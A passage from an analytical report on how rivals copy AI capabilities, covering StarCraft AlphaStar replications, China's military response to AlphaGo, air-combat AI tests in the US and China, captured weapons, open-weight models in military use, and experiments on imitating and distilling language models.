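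After 44 days in the league, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server. Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test how much the human games mattered. The program reached a rating of 1,540 with all its uses of human data and 149 without any, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and soon overtook a network trained on them.

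These replays could be used for training even though the game hides information from players, because the StarCraft software can run a replay again and recover what each player could see at every moment. The student therefore learns from the player's view as well as the player's actions. Blizzard, the game's publisher, had made the human replays public, so DeepMind's rivals had the same kind of data to start from.

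### Rebuilding AlphaStar

DeepMind released AlphaStar's pseudocode, network design and settings, along with the replays of its online games. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* software package added training tools. The replays cover at most 360 games, split among three races and three stages of training. Rivals had far more human games to learn from, as the table shows.

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
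| Developer | DeepMind | Tencent | inspir.ai, Beijing |
| Race | All three | Zerg | Terran |
| Human replays | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 |
| Learned numbers in the network | 139 million | 20 million | 49 million |
| League training | 44 days | 57 days | 58 days |

Tencent's team first tried to follow DeepMind's training method with much less hardware. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report in *TStarBot-X* that their system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. The faithful copy failed when, within a few days, its main program settled on one of two early attacks and stopped exploring. DeepMind's exploiters regularly restarted from the imitation network and quickly caught up with the main program. On Tencent's hardware, one such round with the same number of training steps would have taken more than ten days, and with fewer steps the exploiters were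 too weak to be useful.

Han and colleagues made three main changes. They started exploiters from networks that specialised in particular strategies, and let promising exploiters continue instead of restarting them. They wrote a few rules by hand, such as one to build certain anti-aircraft defences after seeing enemy aircraft. Late in training, they also pulled the program towards a recent version of itself, because the existing pull towards their rather weak imitation network was slowing its progress. The resulting program won all 24 games against two players of Master rank and 11 of 12 against two from Grandmaster, the highest rank. The Masters played Zerg, which was not their usual race, so the Grandmaster results are better evidence.

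SCC's developers started with less information. DeepMind (2019) had outlined its first version of AlphaStar in a blog post that January, nine months before the full paper. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) explain in *SCC* that they took their main ideas from that version and worked out network designs and training methods through their own experiments. They also adopted the reward for following human building plans, which DeepMind introduced in the later version. Each of their programs played the equivalent of 30 years of StarCraft, compared with 200 for each of AlphaStar's.

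In June 2020, 17 months after the blog post, SCC beat two Chinese professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Four games is a small sample, since a program with an even chance in each would win all four one time in 16. SCC also played only Terran against Terran on one map. But it won a game against TIME with a strategy that its makers could not have copied from people. It used large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground, and some human players then took up the strategy.

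The SCC experiments also suggest how useful game records are. Networks trained on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 human replays all peaked at a win rate of just over 70% against the game's strongest non-cheating computer opponent. Training on about 17,000 replays of better players raised the peak to around 85%. More data did help once the researchers adjusted the training to suit it. A rival might therefore get a useful start from a few thousand games by a strong player, but 360 mixed games by AlphaStar would probably be too few.

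OpenDILab's *DI-star* (2021), from the Chinese company SenseTime, makes its training code and finished networks available to anyone. It rates the imitation network at Diamond, two ranks below Grandmaster, and the networks trained further by reinforcement learning at Master or Grandmaster. SenseTime (2022) goes further, claiming that DI-star matched top professionals after five weeks and 100 million games. That is about four times as many games as TStarBot-X played in 57 days, so lighter training does not explain DI-star's success.

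A team at Tencent later watched the released replays of AlphaStar's games and saw that it rarely scouted and lost easily to unusual attacks, such as gun towers built beside its base early in the game. Huang, Wu and colleagues describe ROA-Star, a program they designed to correct these faults, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. ROA-Star learned to predict what its opponent was hiding and earned a reward when scouting improved the prediction. The team also gave its exploiters specific strategies to try.

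ROA-Star trained each program on 64 graphics processors, whereas AlphaStar had used 256 cores of Google's AI chips. ROA-Star won 35 games and lost 30 against four professionals. Three of them played it 20 times each, which gave them time to look for weaknesses. AlphaStar had played its ranked games anonymously, which made it hard for opponents to study and exploit it.

### AlphaGo as a "Sputnik moment"

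In military AI, rivals often have much less to work from than these StarCraft teams had. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, Chinese officers had a public demonstration and a paper about a board game. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*, Chinese strategists concluded from this that an AI could devise better tactics than a human in a game comparable to a wargame, an exercise in commanding simulated forces.

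The comparison is loose, because both sides in Go see everything and start with equal forces. It still fitted ideas gaining support in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study based on Chinese-language sources, reports that the PLA expected AI to become critical to military power and planned to use it for wargaming and command decisions. Some PLA thinkers foresaw battles too fast for humans to follow. A Lawfare discussion of the PLA's response to AlphaGo points out that keeping people in control of every decision could then become a liability.

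Some analysts call AlphaGo's victory China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led the United States to spend heavily on science. In July 2017 China published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
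| May 2015 | The Made in China 2025 plan sets goals for robotics, intelligent manufacturing and self-driving vehicles |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | A three-year plan calls for an AI industry worth billions of yuan by 2018 |
| August 2016 | A five-year science plan calls for progress in AI |
| October 2016 | The US government publishes its own AI research strategy |
| March 2017 | Baidu takes charge of a new national laboratory for deep learning |
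| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | China publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan |

The timing and ambition of China's national AI plan suggest that AlphaGo influenced it. Before the match, China included AI in its plans for manufacturing and robotics. Sixteen months later, it had a separate plan for AI, with the aim of leading the world. Some specialists on the Chinese military conclude that the match helped prompt that decision. The PLA's interest in AlphaGo also shows that the match drew attention far outside computer science.

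But the Chinese government was already moving in this direction. Made in China 2025 came out ten months before the match. The three-year AI plan came out only about two months after it, so officials had probably begun work on the plan before the match. Kania notes that by 2014 China had overtaken the United States in deep learning publications. In February 2017, five months before the national plan, *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (Wu, Wang and Pan, 2017) already described AI as an increasingly popular focus in China and pointed to the country's record of academic publications.

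American policy is a rival explanation. Kania finds that careful study of US military projects shaped the PLA's early thinking about AI, and that Chinese officers feared falling a generation behind. The US strategy of October 2016 would have given them a reason to act even if AlphaGo had lost. The match most likely made an existing policy more urgent and more ambitious. Only records of how officials drafted the 2017 plan could show how much of the change was due to AlphaGo.

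### Programs that play wargames

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA) soon had its own wargame program, CASIA-Prophet 1.0. In September 2017, 18 months after Lee Sedol's defeat, it beat human teams by seven games to one, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A program only as strong as its opponents would do at least that well in about one of every 28 such matches. CASIA-Prophet's developers could not have reused AlphaGo's search without major changes, because that search was designed for a game in which both players see the whole board.

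More Chinese researchers turned to wargames after AlphaStar. Wargames are closer to real fighting than StarCraft is, because the two sides have unequal forces and chance plays a larger role. AlphaStar's success also encouraged China and the United States to fund programs that might eventually advise commanders in battle.

CASIA later built AlphaWar, which learns from military strategists' play and from games against itself. Chen reports in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that experienced strategists who played with or against it for many rounds could not tell it was a machine. Its developers call this passing the Turing test, but acknowledge that AlphaWar trails the best human strategists at coordinating units and using weapons. A humanlike opponent may still be good for training, since it could avoid a drawback of chess computers, which did not make human mistakes.

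The PLA also wants a more realistic "blue force", the side that plays the enemy in its exercises. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who designed the PLA's first large computer wargame, has explored using AI for this. Such a program would have to imitate a foreign military, and hidden information is a serious obstacle to that. Chinese observers may see where American ships and aircraft go during an exercise, but they usually can't see what the commanders knew or what orders they considered and rejected. Self-play in a simulator can produce a strong opponent without that knowledge, but the opponent may not fight as American forces would.

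Newer Chinese systems are meant to help with real decisions. In an article published by Taiwan's navy, Chang Chih-wei (張志威) warns that two of them, Prophet and Battle Skull, can speed up command decisions and infer what an opponent is hiding. Chang fears that this would undermine Taiwan's plans to conceal its forces so that they survive an attack. The article recommends that the navy feed the systems corrupted data and use decoys. It is a warning from a likely opponent and doesn't test either system, but the remedy makes sense, because a program that infers hidden positions from its observations will make mistakes if its opponent controls some of them.

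In the United States, Strategy Robot, one of Sandholm's two companies, applies his laboratory's methods for strategic reasoning to defence and intelligence. The poker program Pluribus includes much of the same technology, so a foreign military could learn some of the general approach from the *Science* paper on it. It would still have to build its own simulator, and the paper would not show how the company had adapted the method to military problems.

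## Air combat: what a military rival can and cannot copy

In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced American F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, in a match streamed publicly online. In 2023 Chinese military researchers reported that their AI had won a dogfight between two real drones. There is no public evidence that either country trained a system on the other's flights. Both seem to have relied on similar published methods, and each had to do its own flight testing.

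The table sets the main steps side by side.

| Date | Country | Event | What outsiders could learn | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | US | AI beats a human pilot 5–0 in simulated F-16s | Live video, the contest format, later the runner-up's method | The winner's code and weights |
| June 2021 | China | State media report that pilots are losing to AI in a simulator | That the AI learned from pilots' tactics | The scenarios and the training method |
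| Before October 2022 | China | AI-flown drone beats a human-flown drone | A journal paper, published in 2023 | The date of the flight |
| December 2022 | US | AI flies a modified F-16, the X-62A, against simulated opponents | The number of flights and the types of combat | The AI programs and the flight data |
| 2023 | US | AI-flown X-62A fights a human-flown F-16 | That it happened, and how close the aircraft came | Who won |
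| April 2026 | US | AI on the X-62A intercepts real aircraft using an infrared sensor | The number of intercepts, four months later | The AI programs and the sensor data |
| July 2026 | US | AI flies a converted standard F-16 | An outline of the conversion kit | The AI program |
| November 2026 | China | A stealth drone, the GJ-11, carries out its first live-fire strike and flies with crewed fighters | Official footage | How much the drone decides for itself |

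### What viewers of AlphaDogfight could learn

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to increase pilots' trust in AI. Eight teams entered programs. The winner, built by the Maryland company Heron Systems, then fought a National Guard pilot with the call sign Banger, who had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The program won all five fights. If it had only been his equal, it would have had about a 1 in 32 chance of doing so.

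The conditions favoured the program. Aviation Today (2020) quotes one of the event's hosts, an Air Force weapons school graduate, who called the program's aim "superhuman" but pointed out that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which pilots never have in combat.

DARPA held the contest in public and streamed the final on YouTube, and Heron took questions on its own channel. About 10,000 people from 93 countries signed up to watch before registration closed, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020). In 2021 the runner-up, Lockheed Martin, published a paper on its method, a form of reinforcement learning. The simulated F-16 came from JSBSim, an open-source program that anyone can download.

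The video by itself would have been poor training data, mainly because there was too little of it. If each of the five fights had lasted five minutes and a rival had recovered ten positions per second from the screen, the video would have yielded 15,000 positions. That is about a third of the number in AlphaGo's published games, which were themselves far too few to train a strong Go network. Hidden information was a smaller obstacle, because the flight paths on the screen contained most of the information available to Heron's program. A rival could generate the same amount of flying in JSBSim within minutes.

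Viewers could still pick up ideas. Heron's program won largely with precise head-on gun attacks, which air forces usually ban in training because they risk a collision. A rival that saw this could reward its own program for such attacks, or train it to avoid them.

### Did the Chinese researchers copy?

The first widely noticed Chinese report appeared in June 2021 in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper. Fang Guoyu, a pilot who had won an air combat competition, could beat an AI opponent in a simulator at first but not later, according to Janes, a defence publisher. TWZ's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* cites another state newspaper, Global Times, which reported that Fang narrowly won one session with a carefully planned tactic and that the AI used the same tactic to beat him in the next.

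If that account is accurate, the AI learned by watching a rival, but that rival was a Chinese pilot in a Chinese simulator. Global Times also wrote that the system had been in use for "years", so its developers may have started before AlphaDogfight. TWZ cautions that the whole story comes from state media.

The 2023 report has more substance. A team led by Huang Juntao, at a military aerodynamics centre in Sichuan, flew two small drones against each other, one controlled by AI and the other by a person on the ground. The AI got behind its opponent and stayed there, and the team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds, according to The Defense Post. ForkLog's *AI pilot beats human in aerial dogfight in 90 seconds* reports that the AI ran on a Jetson TX2, a small commercial computer from the American company Nvidia.

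Huang's team submitted the paper in October, after its own flight and before the US military's first AI flights on the X-62A in December, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*. The paper therefore could not have been a hurried imitation of the American flights, although it appeared a month after they were announced.

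AlphaDogfight is a more plausible influence. The South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the same centre had already compared an earlier simulation with American technology and claimed that their program learned thousands of times faster. They therefore knew what Heron had achieved, and its win may have helped them choose a goal or obtain funding. This does not show that they had Heron's program or trained on its fights.

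The lag is hard to measure because the two countries tested different aircraft. Huang's drone fight came at most 26 months after Heron's win, while DARPA took 28 months to move from that win to the X-62A. By those dates, China was slightly ahead in live flight. But losing a small drone costs little, and the X-62A is a full-sized fighter with people on board. The South China Morning Post later judged that the United States had begun testing air-combat AI earlier, which is right for fighters.

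In air combat, a lack of evidence of copying is weaker proof that none occurred than it is in Go. Outsiders could test ELF OpenGo and KataGo for shared flaws, but nobody outside the two militaries can run these air-combat programs, and a successful theft might leave no public trace. Still, the Chinese researchers could have achieved their results without theft, because they had the published methods, a simulator and their own pilots.

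### From a simulator to a weapon

A program trained in a simulator learns how the simulated aircraft responds. If the real aircraft rolls a little more slowly, the program will be slightly out of position after each manoeuvre, and these errors can build up quickly in continuous control. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), a team of AI developers and test pilots made 12 flights on the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some of the AI programs fought simulated opponents at long range and others practised dogfighting. They had no major problems, but DARPA (2023) reported "some differences compared to simulation-based results". A safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary.

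To correct those differences, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, the U.S. Air Force reported. By the end, in 2023, the X-62A was manoeuvring against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* announced this in April 2024. The two aircraft came within about 610 metres of each other, but the announcement did not disclose which had the advantage, as The Asia Business Daily's *Top Gun vs AI Fighter Jet Aerial Combat First Reveal* notes.

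A rival who read every announcement would know that the software needed heavy revision, but not what the revisions were. Even a stolen copy would be designed for the F-16. China's J-20 fighter has a different shape, weight and engine, so Chinese engineers would have to retrain the software on an accurate model of the J-20 and then run their own flight tests.

#### Sensor data

Heron's program received the opponent's exact position, whereas an aircraft in combat has to work it out from sensors. In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared pod that detects heat from other aircraft. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes how AI programs used the pod's live data to steer the X-62A towards airborne targets. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that they completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. Infrared sensors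 show the direction of a target much better than its distance. The next upgrade will add a radar, which measures distance directly.

A Chinese team led by Lin Zhiwei wants to predict an opposing aircraft's next manoeuvre by watching the movable surfaces on its wings and tail, which shift before it turns. According to The Star's *China's red-eye AI just killed human pilots' last hope to win* (2025), the team modified YOLOv8, a publicly available network that finds objects in images, to detect movements of a few millimetres in infrared pictures. A second network then predicts the manoeuvre from these movements.

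The idea is sensible, but the claimed precision would be very hard to achieve in combat. Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so at an infrared wavelength of 4 micrometres, a lens 10 centimetres wide can separate details 1 kilometre away only if they are at least about 5 centimetres apart. Software can locate a sharp edge more finely than that, but this is harder when both aircraft are turning and vibrating. A rudder swinging through a large angle would be much easier to see.

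Watching a rival helps most with identifying its aircraft and predicting what they will do. A network that has to recognise the movements of an American F-15, the example Lin's team cites, needs pictures of F-15s. China can record American aircraft near its coast, and the United States can do the same with Chinese ones. Such recordings would be of little use to either side for teaching its own aircraft to fly.

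#### Testing on ordinary aircraft

The X-62A is a single, specially equipped aircraft, so the Air Force and DARPA have converted several standard F-16s to test more programs. DARPA (2026) announced their first AI-controlled flights in July. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control, so engineers don't have to prove the whole aircraft safe again each time they change the AI.

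Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI now routinely flies mock dogfights and that the next goal is combat beyond visual range. Pilots in such combat may never see their opponents and have to infer what they are doing, as StarCraft players do. DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI will perform in this kind of combat and whether people can trust it.

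#### Crews and doctrine

Both countries want uncrewed aircraft to fly with crewed fighters, which requires pilots who know what to delegate and commanders who know when to send the drones. The American aircraft are called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. One of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, had flown beside F-35 fighters by September 2026, but the company was still working towards demonstrating true teamwork, according to *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026). Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the aircraft have since joined their largest evaluation so far.

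China's GJ-11 looks further along, at least in public. In November 2026, state media showed it teamed with J-16 and J-20 fighters and announced its first live-fire strike (Newdick, *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, 2026). In October, a related drone, the GJ-21, took off from and landed on an amphibious assault ship, according to CNA's *China says stealth attack drone makes first takeoff, landing on amphibious ship* (2026). These are achievements in building and operating aircraft, but they don't show whether the drones could win a dogfight or whether their crews were issuing every important command.

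People with this kind of experience can take it to another country. In October 2022 Britain's defence ministry warned that up to 30 former British military pilots had gone to China to train its forces. They could explain how Western pilots think and plan, which a rival could not learn from video of a dogfight.

### Three theories of how military technology spreads

Political scientists were arguing about how fast rivals catch up long before these tests. Three theories lead to different expectations about AI.

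#### Money and organisation

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies his "adoption capacity" theory, which holds that the spread of an innovation depends on its cost and how much it disrupts the organisations that adopt it. The Royal Navy built the first aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals were devoted to battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for those ships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers to attack. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carriers and failed.

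According to Horowitz, if militaries can adapt commercial AI, it will spread quickly and the first to adopt it will gain little. If the important uses come from military research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders will keep their advantage for longer. He notes that training is expensive, but a finished program needs much less computing power to run and is easy to copy.

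The Chinese research fits the commercial future well because Huang's drone uses a commercial Nvidia computer and Lin's project uses a public image network. Horowitz also expected organisations to resist. He pointed to the US Air Force, which was run by fighter pilots and had been hesitant about uncrewed aircraft, and to the cancellation of the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on a carrier. The Air Force's current tests suggest that this resistance has weakened. The theory allows for that change but doesn't predict its timing. Horowitz warns that arguments about organisational culture can become circular if the only evidence of an organisation's openness is that it adopted the technology.

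#### Complexity

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to imitate than they were a century ago. They compare Germany's naval race with Britain before 1914 to China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. In an interview with Gady (2019), Andrea Gilli explained that stolen blueprints are not enough because much of the know-how is unwritten and divided among a great many people. Mauro Gilli added that a perfect part can still fail because it reacts chemically with the part next to it.

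Jet engines were their best example. China had worked on them since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. By 2021 it was displaying J-20s with Chinese-made engines, which supports the claim that catching up takes decades but also shows that it can be done.

A copied computer file works exactly as well as the original, which may not be true of a copied turbine blade. But the program has to work with an aircraft, its sensors and its weapons, and the 100,000 lines of changes support Gilli and Gilli on this point. So does the FH-97A, a Chinese drone. Its first version, shown as a mock-up in 2021, closely resembled the American XQ-58A, which the US Air Force flew with AI software in a test in August 2023 (AFRL, *AI-Enabled Air Vehicle Accomplishes Tactical Testing*, 2023). By the time photographs of an FH-97A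 in flight appeared around the Zhuhai airshow in late 2026, its design had changed considerably (Newdick, *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*, 2026). Its designers could copy the American drone's outline from photographs, but they needed about five more years to show an aircraft in flight.

Gilli and Gilli were less accurate about cheap drones. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away" and that reliable drones were harder to develop than most people thought. Russia and Ukraine have since used millions of drones. Most are simple, short-range machines that are easy to replace, so perfection matters less than in a stealth fighter. The theory therefore applies best to expensive weapons that have to survive. The Diplomat (2019) also objected that Gilli and Gilli gave little attention to the arms trade, through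 which a country may be able to buy a weapon it can't copy.

#### A whole economy

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI to electricity. It describes both as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on changes in other technologies. Such a technology should change warfare slowly and in many ways at once, and favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

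Radio shows how slow this can be. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but its worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. Germany didn't equip its whole air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy took about 15 years to make full use of radio, partly because captains saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

Ding and Dafoe test their theory by comparing Britain with Russia. Russia's army promoted electrical research, and its electric mines were good enough for the Japanese to study. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts. When the First World War began, its forces had few telephones and knew too little about encrypting radio messages. German commanders learned the Russian army's marching orders and captured 100,000 men at the Battle of Tannenberg.

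A general lack of development might explain this just as well, so Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which need a narrower range of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any foreign ones, so it was much closer to Britain in submarines. The check is clever but involves only two countries. Russia's submarines also relied on German engines, so weak industry held them back too.

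Horowitz expects commercial AI to narrow the gap between militaries. Ding and Dafoe reply that followers won't necessarily catch up, because buying one good system is much easier than changing an entire force. They also expect AI to matter more in intelligence, logistics and communications than in any single weapon.

| Theory | What it predicts for AI | Evidence that fits | Evidence that fits less well |
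|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz: money and organisation | Commercial AI spreads fast, unless it threatens powerful groups in the military | Chinese air-combat research using commercial chips and public software | The American air force now tests uncrewed fighters on a large scale |
| Gilli and Gilli: complexity | Designs help little without long engineering experience | Heavy revision of the X-62A's software; the FH-97A's five years from mock-up to public flight | Cheap drones in Ukraine |
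| Ding and Dafoe: a whole economy | Slow, broad change that favours countries with strong AI industries | The United States and China lead in both civilian and military AI | Russia's quick use of imported AI chips in drones |

The theories partly describe different things. Horowitz's commercial scenario best describes the trained program, which is cheap to copy and can be made with public methods. Gilli and Gilli are more convincing about the aircraft it would fly. Ding and Dafoe's claim is about whole militaries over decades, so ten years after AlphaGo it is too early to judge. Their theory is also hard to use for predicting whether China or the United States will gain the advantage, since both have large AI industries. It gives a clearer prediction for countries that have to import the technology.

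### Captured weapons

A military can also learn by getting hold of a rival's weapon. In December 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 stealth drone almost intact. In 2014 Iran displayed what it called a flying copy, and Israel said that an Iranian drone it shot down in February 2018 was based on the RQ-170. Iran had reproduced the general shape within a few years, but there is no good evidence that it matched the original's stealth or sensors.

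A rival gains more from capturing an autonomous weapon than from capturing a remotely piloted drone. The autonomous weapon has to carry its trained network on board, while the drone's pilot, whose skill is the most valuable part of the system, can stay far away. If engineers can read the weights from the autonomous weapon's memory, they have a private copy of the network.

A rival that recovered the network from a drone could use it to fly its own drones, but only if they had similar airframes and sensors. It would not have the simulator, training data or staff that produced the network, so it could not easily build the next version. Finding the network's weaknesses would probably be more useful. The researchers who beat KataGo needed about a million training games against it, and an army can't fight a million battles against an enemy's drone. With the recovered network and a simulator, however,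 it could search for a flight path or paint pattern that makes the drone miss.

The drone's owner can make this harder by encrypting the weights, erasing the key if the drone crashes, and updating the network often. But an update may not remove the weakness, since retrained versions of KataGo still lost to new attacks.

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have plenty of enemy wreckage to study. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone called the V2U, which it said could find and choose targets by itself. Its computer was a Chinese-made unit built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a newer relative of the one in Huang's drone. Russia obtained an important ability from commercial parts despite sanctions, which supports Horowitz, and it again depends on foreign suppliers, as in Ding and Dafoe's account of 1914. There seems to be no documented case of either side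 putting a captured network into its own weapons, though neither would have much reason to announce it.

### Open-weight models in military use

A rival can download a model whose developer has released it publicly, without having to capture it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at several Chinese institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight language model Llama. They called the result ChatBIT and designed it to process intelligence and answer questions for military decision-makers. The version they used had 13 billion weights. At two bytes each, these take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

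Meta's licence banned military use, and the company called ChatBIT unauthorised, but it had no practical way to enforce the ban because it could not switch off a downloaded copy. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The researchers' paper dated from June 2024, only 16 months after Meta released the first Llama.

ChatBIT was probably not very capable. Its developers adapted it with only about 100,000 military dialogue records, and Meta dismissed its base model as outdated. The case shows that Chinese military researchers could use an American model, but not that the PLA depended on it or put it into service.

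Chinese developers have since released open-weight models that are much better than the early Llama, so the PLA has less need for American ones. In October 2025 Reuters described military purchasing notices, patents and research papers that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company's family of models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a self-driving military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but the figure doesn't show whether the assessments were any good. Purchasing notices and patents show what organisations want to build, which may be more than they have in use.

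Language models are too slow to fly a fighter through a dogfight. They are more useful for summarising reports, writing software and comparing plans, work in which Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter most. A military that downloads a model still needs secure computers, its own data and officers who can recognise a bad answer. But it avoids the cost of training a large model, and it doesn't have to send secret questions to a foreign company. If a Chinese developer has distilled a closed American model, an allegation discussed in a later section, the PLA could gain some of that model's abilities without querying it.

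## Language models: experiments on how much ability imitation transfers

A rival developer that trains its model on a stronger language model's answers can copy some abilities much more easily than others. The first imitations of ChatGPT, in 2023, picked up its style but little of its knowledge. By 2025, models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning could come close to it in mathematics. Imitators still fall well short of the models they learn from on long tasks that involve operating a computer. Specialists disagree about how much a rival gains from copying overall.

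### Early copies of ChatGPT

In *Alpaca* (March 2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University describe a model that seemed to match one of OpenAI's best and cost less than $600 to make. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 175 tasks written by people and had it generate 52,000 new ones with answers, which cost under $500. They then trained a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters on these examples, which took three hours and cost under $100.

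Five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. But the test covered only single requests, such as writing an email. Alpaca also often made up facts. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether such copies were as good as they looked. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ChatGPT conversations collected from public sources. About 70 paid raters compared the copies' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and judged around 70% of the copies' answers to be at least as good.

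Tests with known answers gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter LLaMA | 13-billion-parameter LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

General imitation made the models worse at answering factual questions. Narrow imitation worked much better, closing 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. Adding more general conversations didn't improve coding or problem-solving either, but starting from a larger model did.

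The raters missed this because the copies imitated ChatGPT's style well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the best-trained copy 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The copies also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text than the original LLaMA.

Gudibande and colleagues explain that a language model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training, which uses perhaps a thousand times more text than their imitation training did. A few thousand answers can teach the model how to present what it knows, but each new fact it learns helps it answer very few other questions. Training it to give answers it has no basis for may also teach it to guess. They concluded that imitation posed little threat to a company with a much better underlying model, but two companies with equally good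 ones could easily copy each other's behaviour.

### Learning from written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems from 2024, DeepSeek's R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote 711. In its working, R1 tries an approach, checks the result and goes back when something is wrong. A student model can use these methods on new problems, provided it has already learned the mathematics.

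In an experiment reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families to reproduce 800,000 samples from R1, with no reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

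| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (for comparison) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

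The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did much worse at science and programming. This fits the earlier finding that methods are easier to copy than knowledge. The Llama student had more than twice as many parameters as the largest Qwen student and was better at science but slightly worse at mathematics.

The students could do better with more computation per question. When the 32-billion-parameter student made 64 attempts at each AIME problem and gave its most common answer, its score rose to 83.3%, above R1's score on a single attempt. R1 also improved with this kind of voting, reaching 86.7%. Voting uses extra computation to improve a model's answers, much as search improves the choice of moves in Go and chess. DeepSeek also tried a search like AlphaGo's in training but couldn't make it work well, because text has far more possible continuations than a board game and it was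 hard to train a network to judge a half-finished answer.

The models trained on R1's outputs may simply have had more data to learn from than the models trained to imitate ChatGPT. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the R1 training data came to about 4 billion tokens. That is about 27 times as much as Gudibande and colleagues' largest set.

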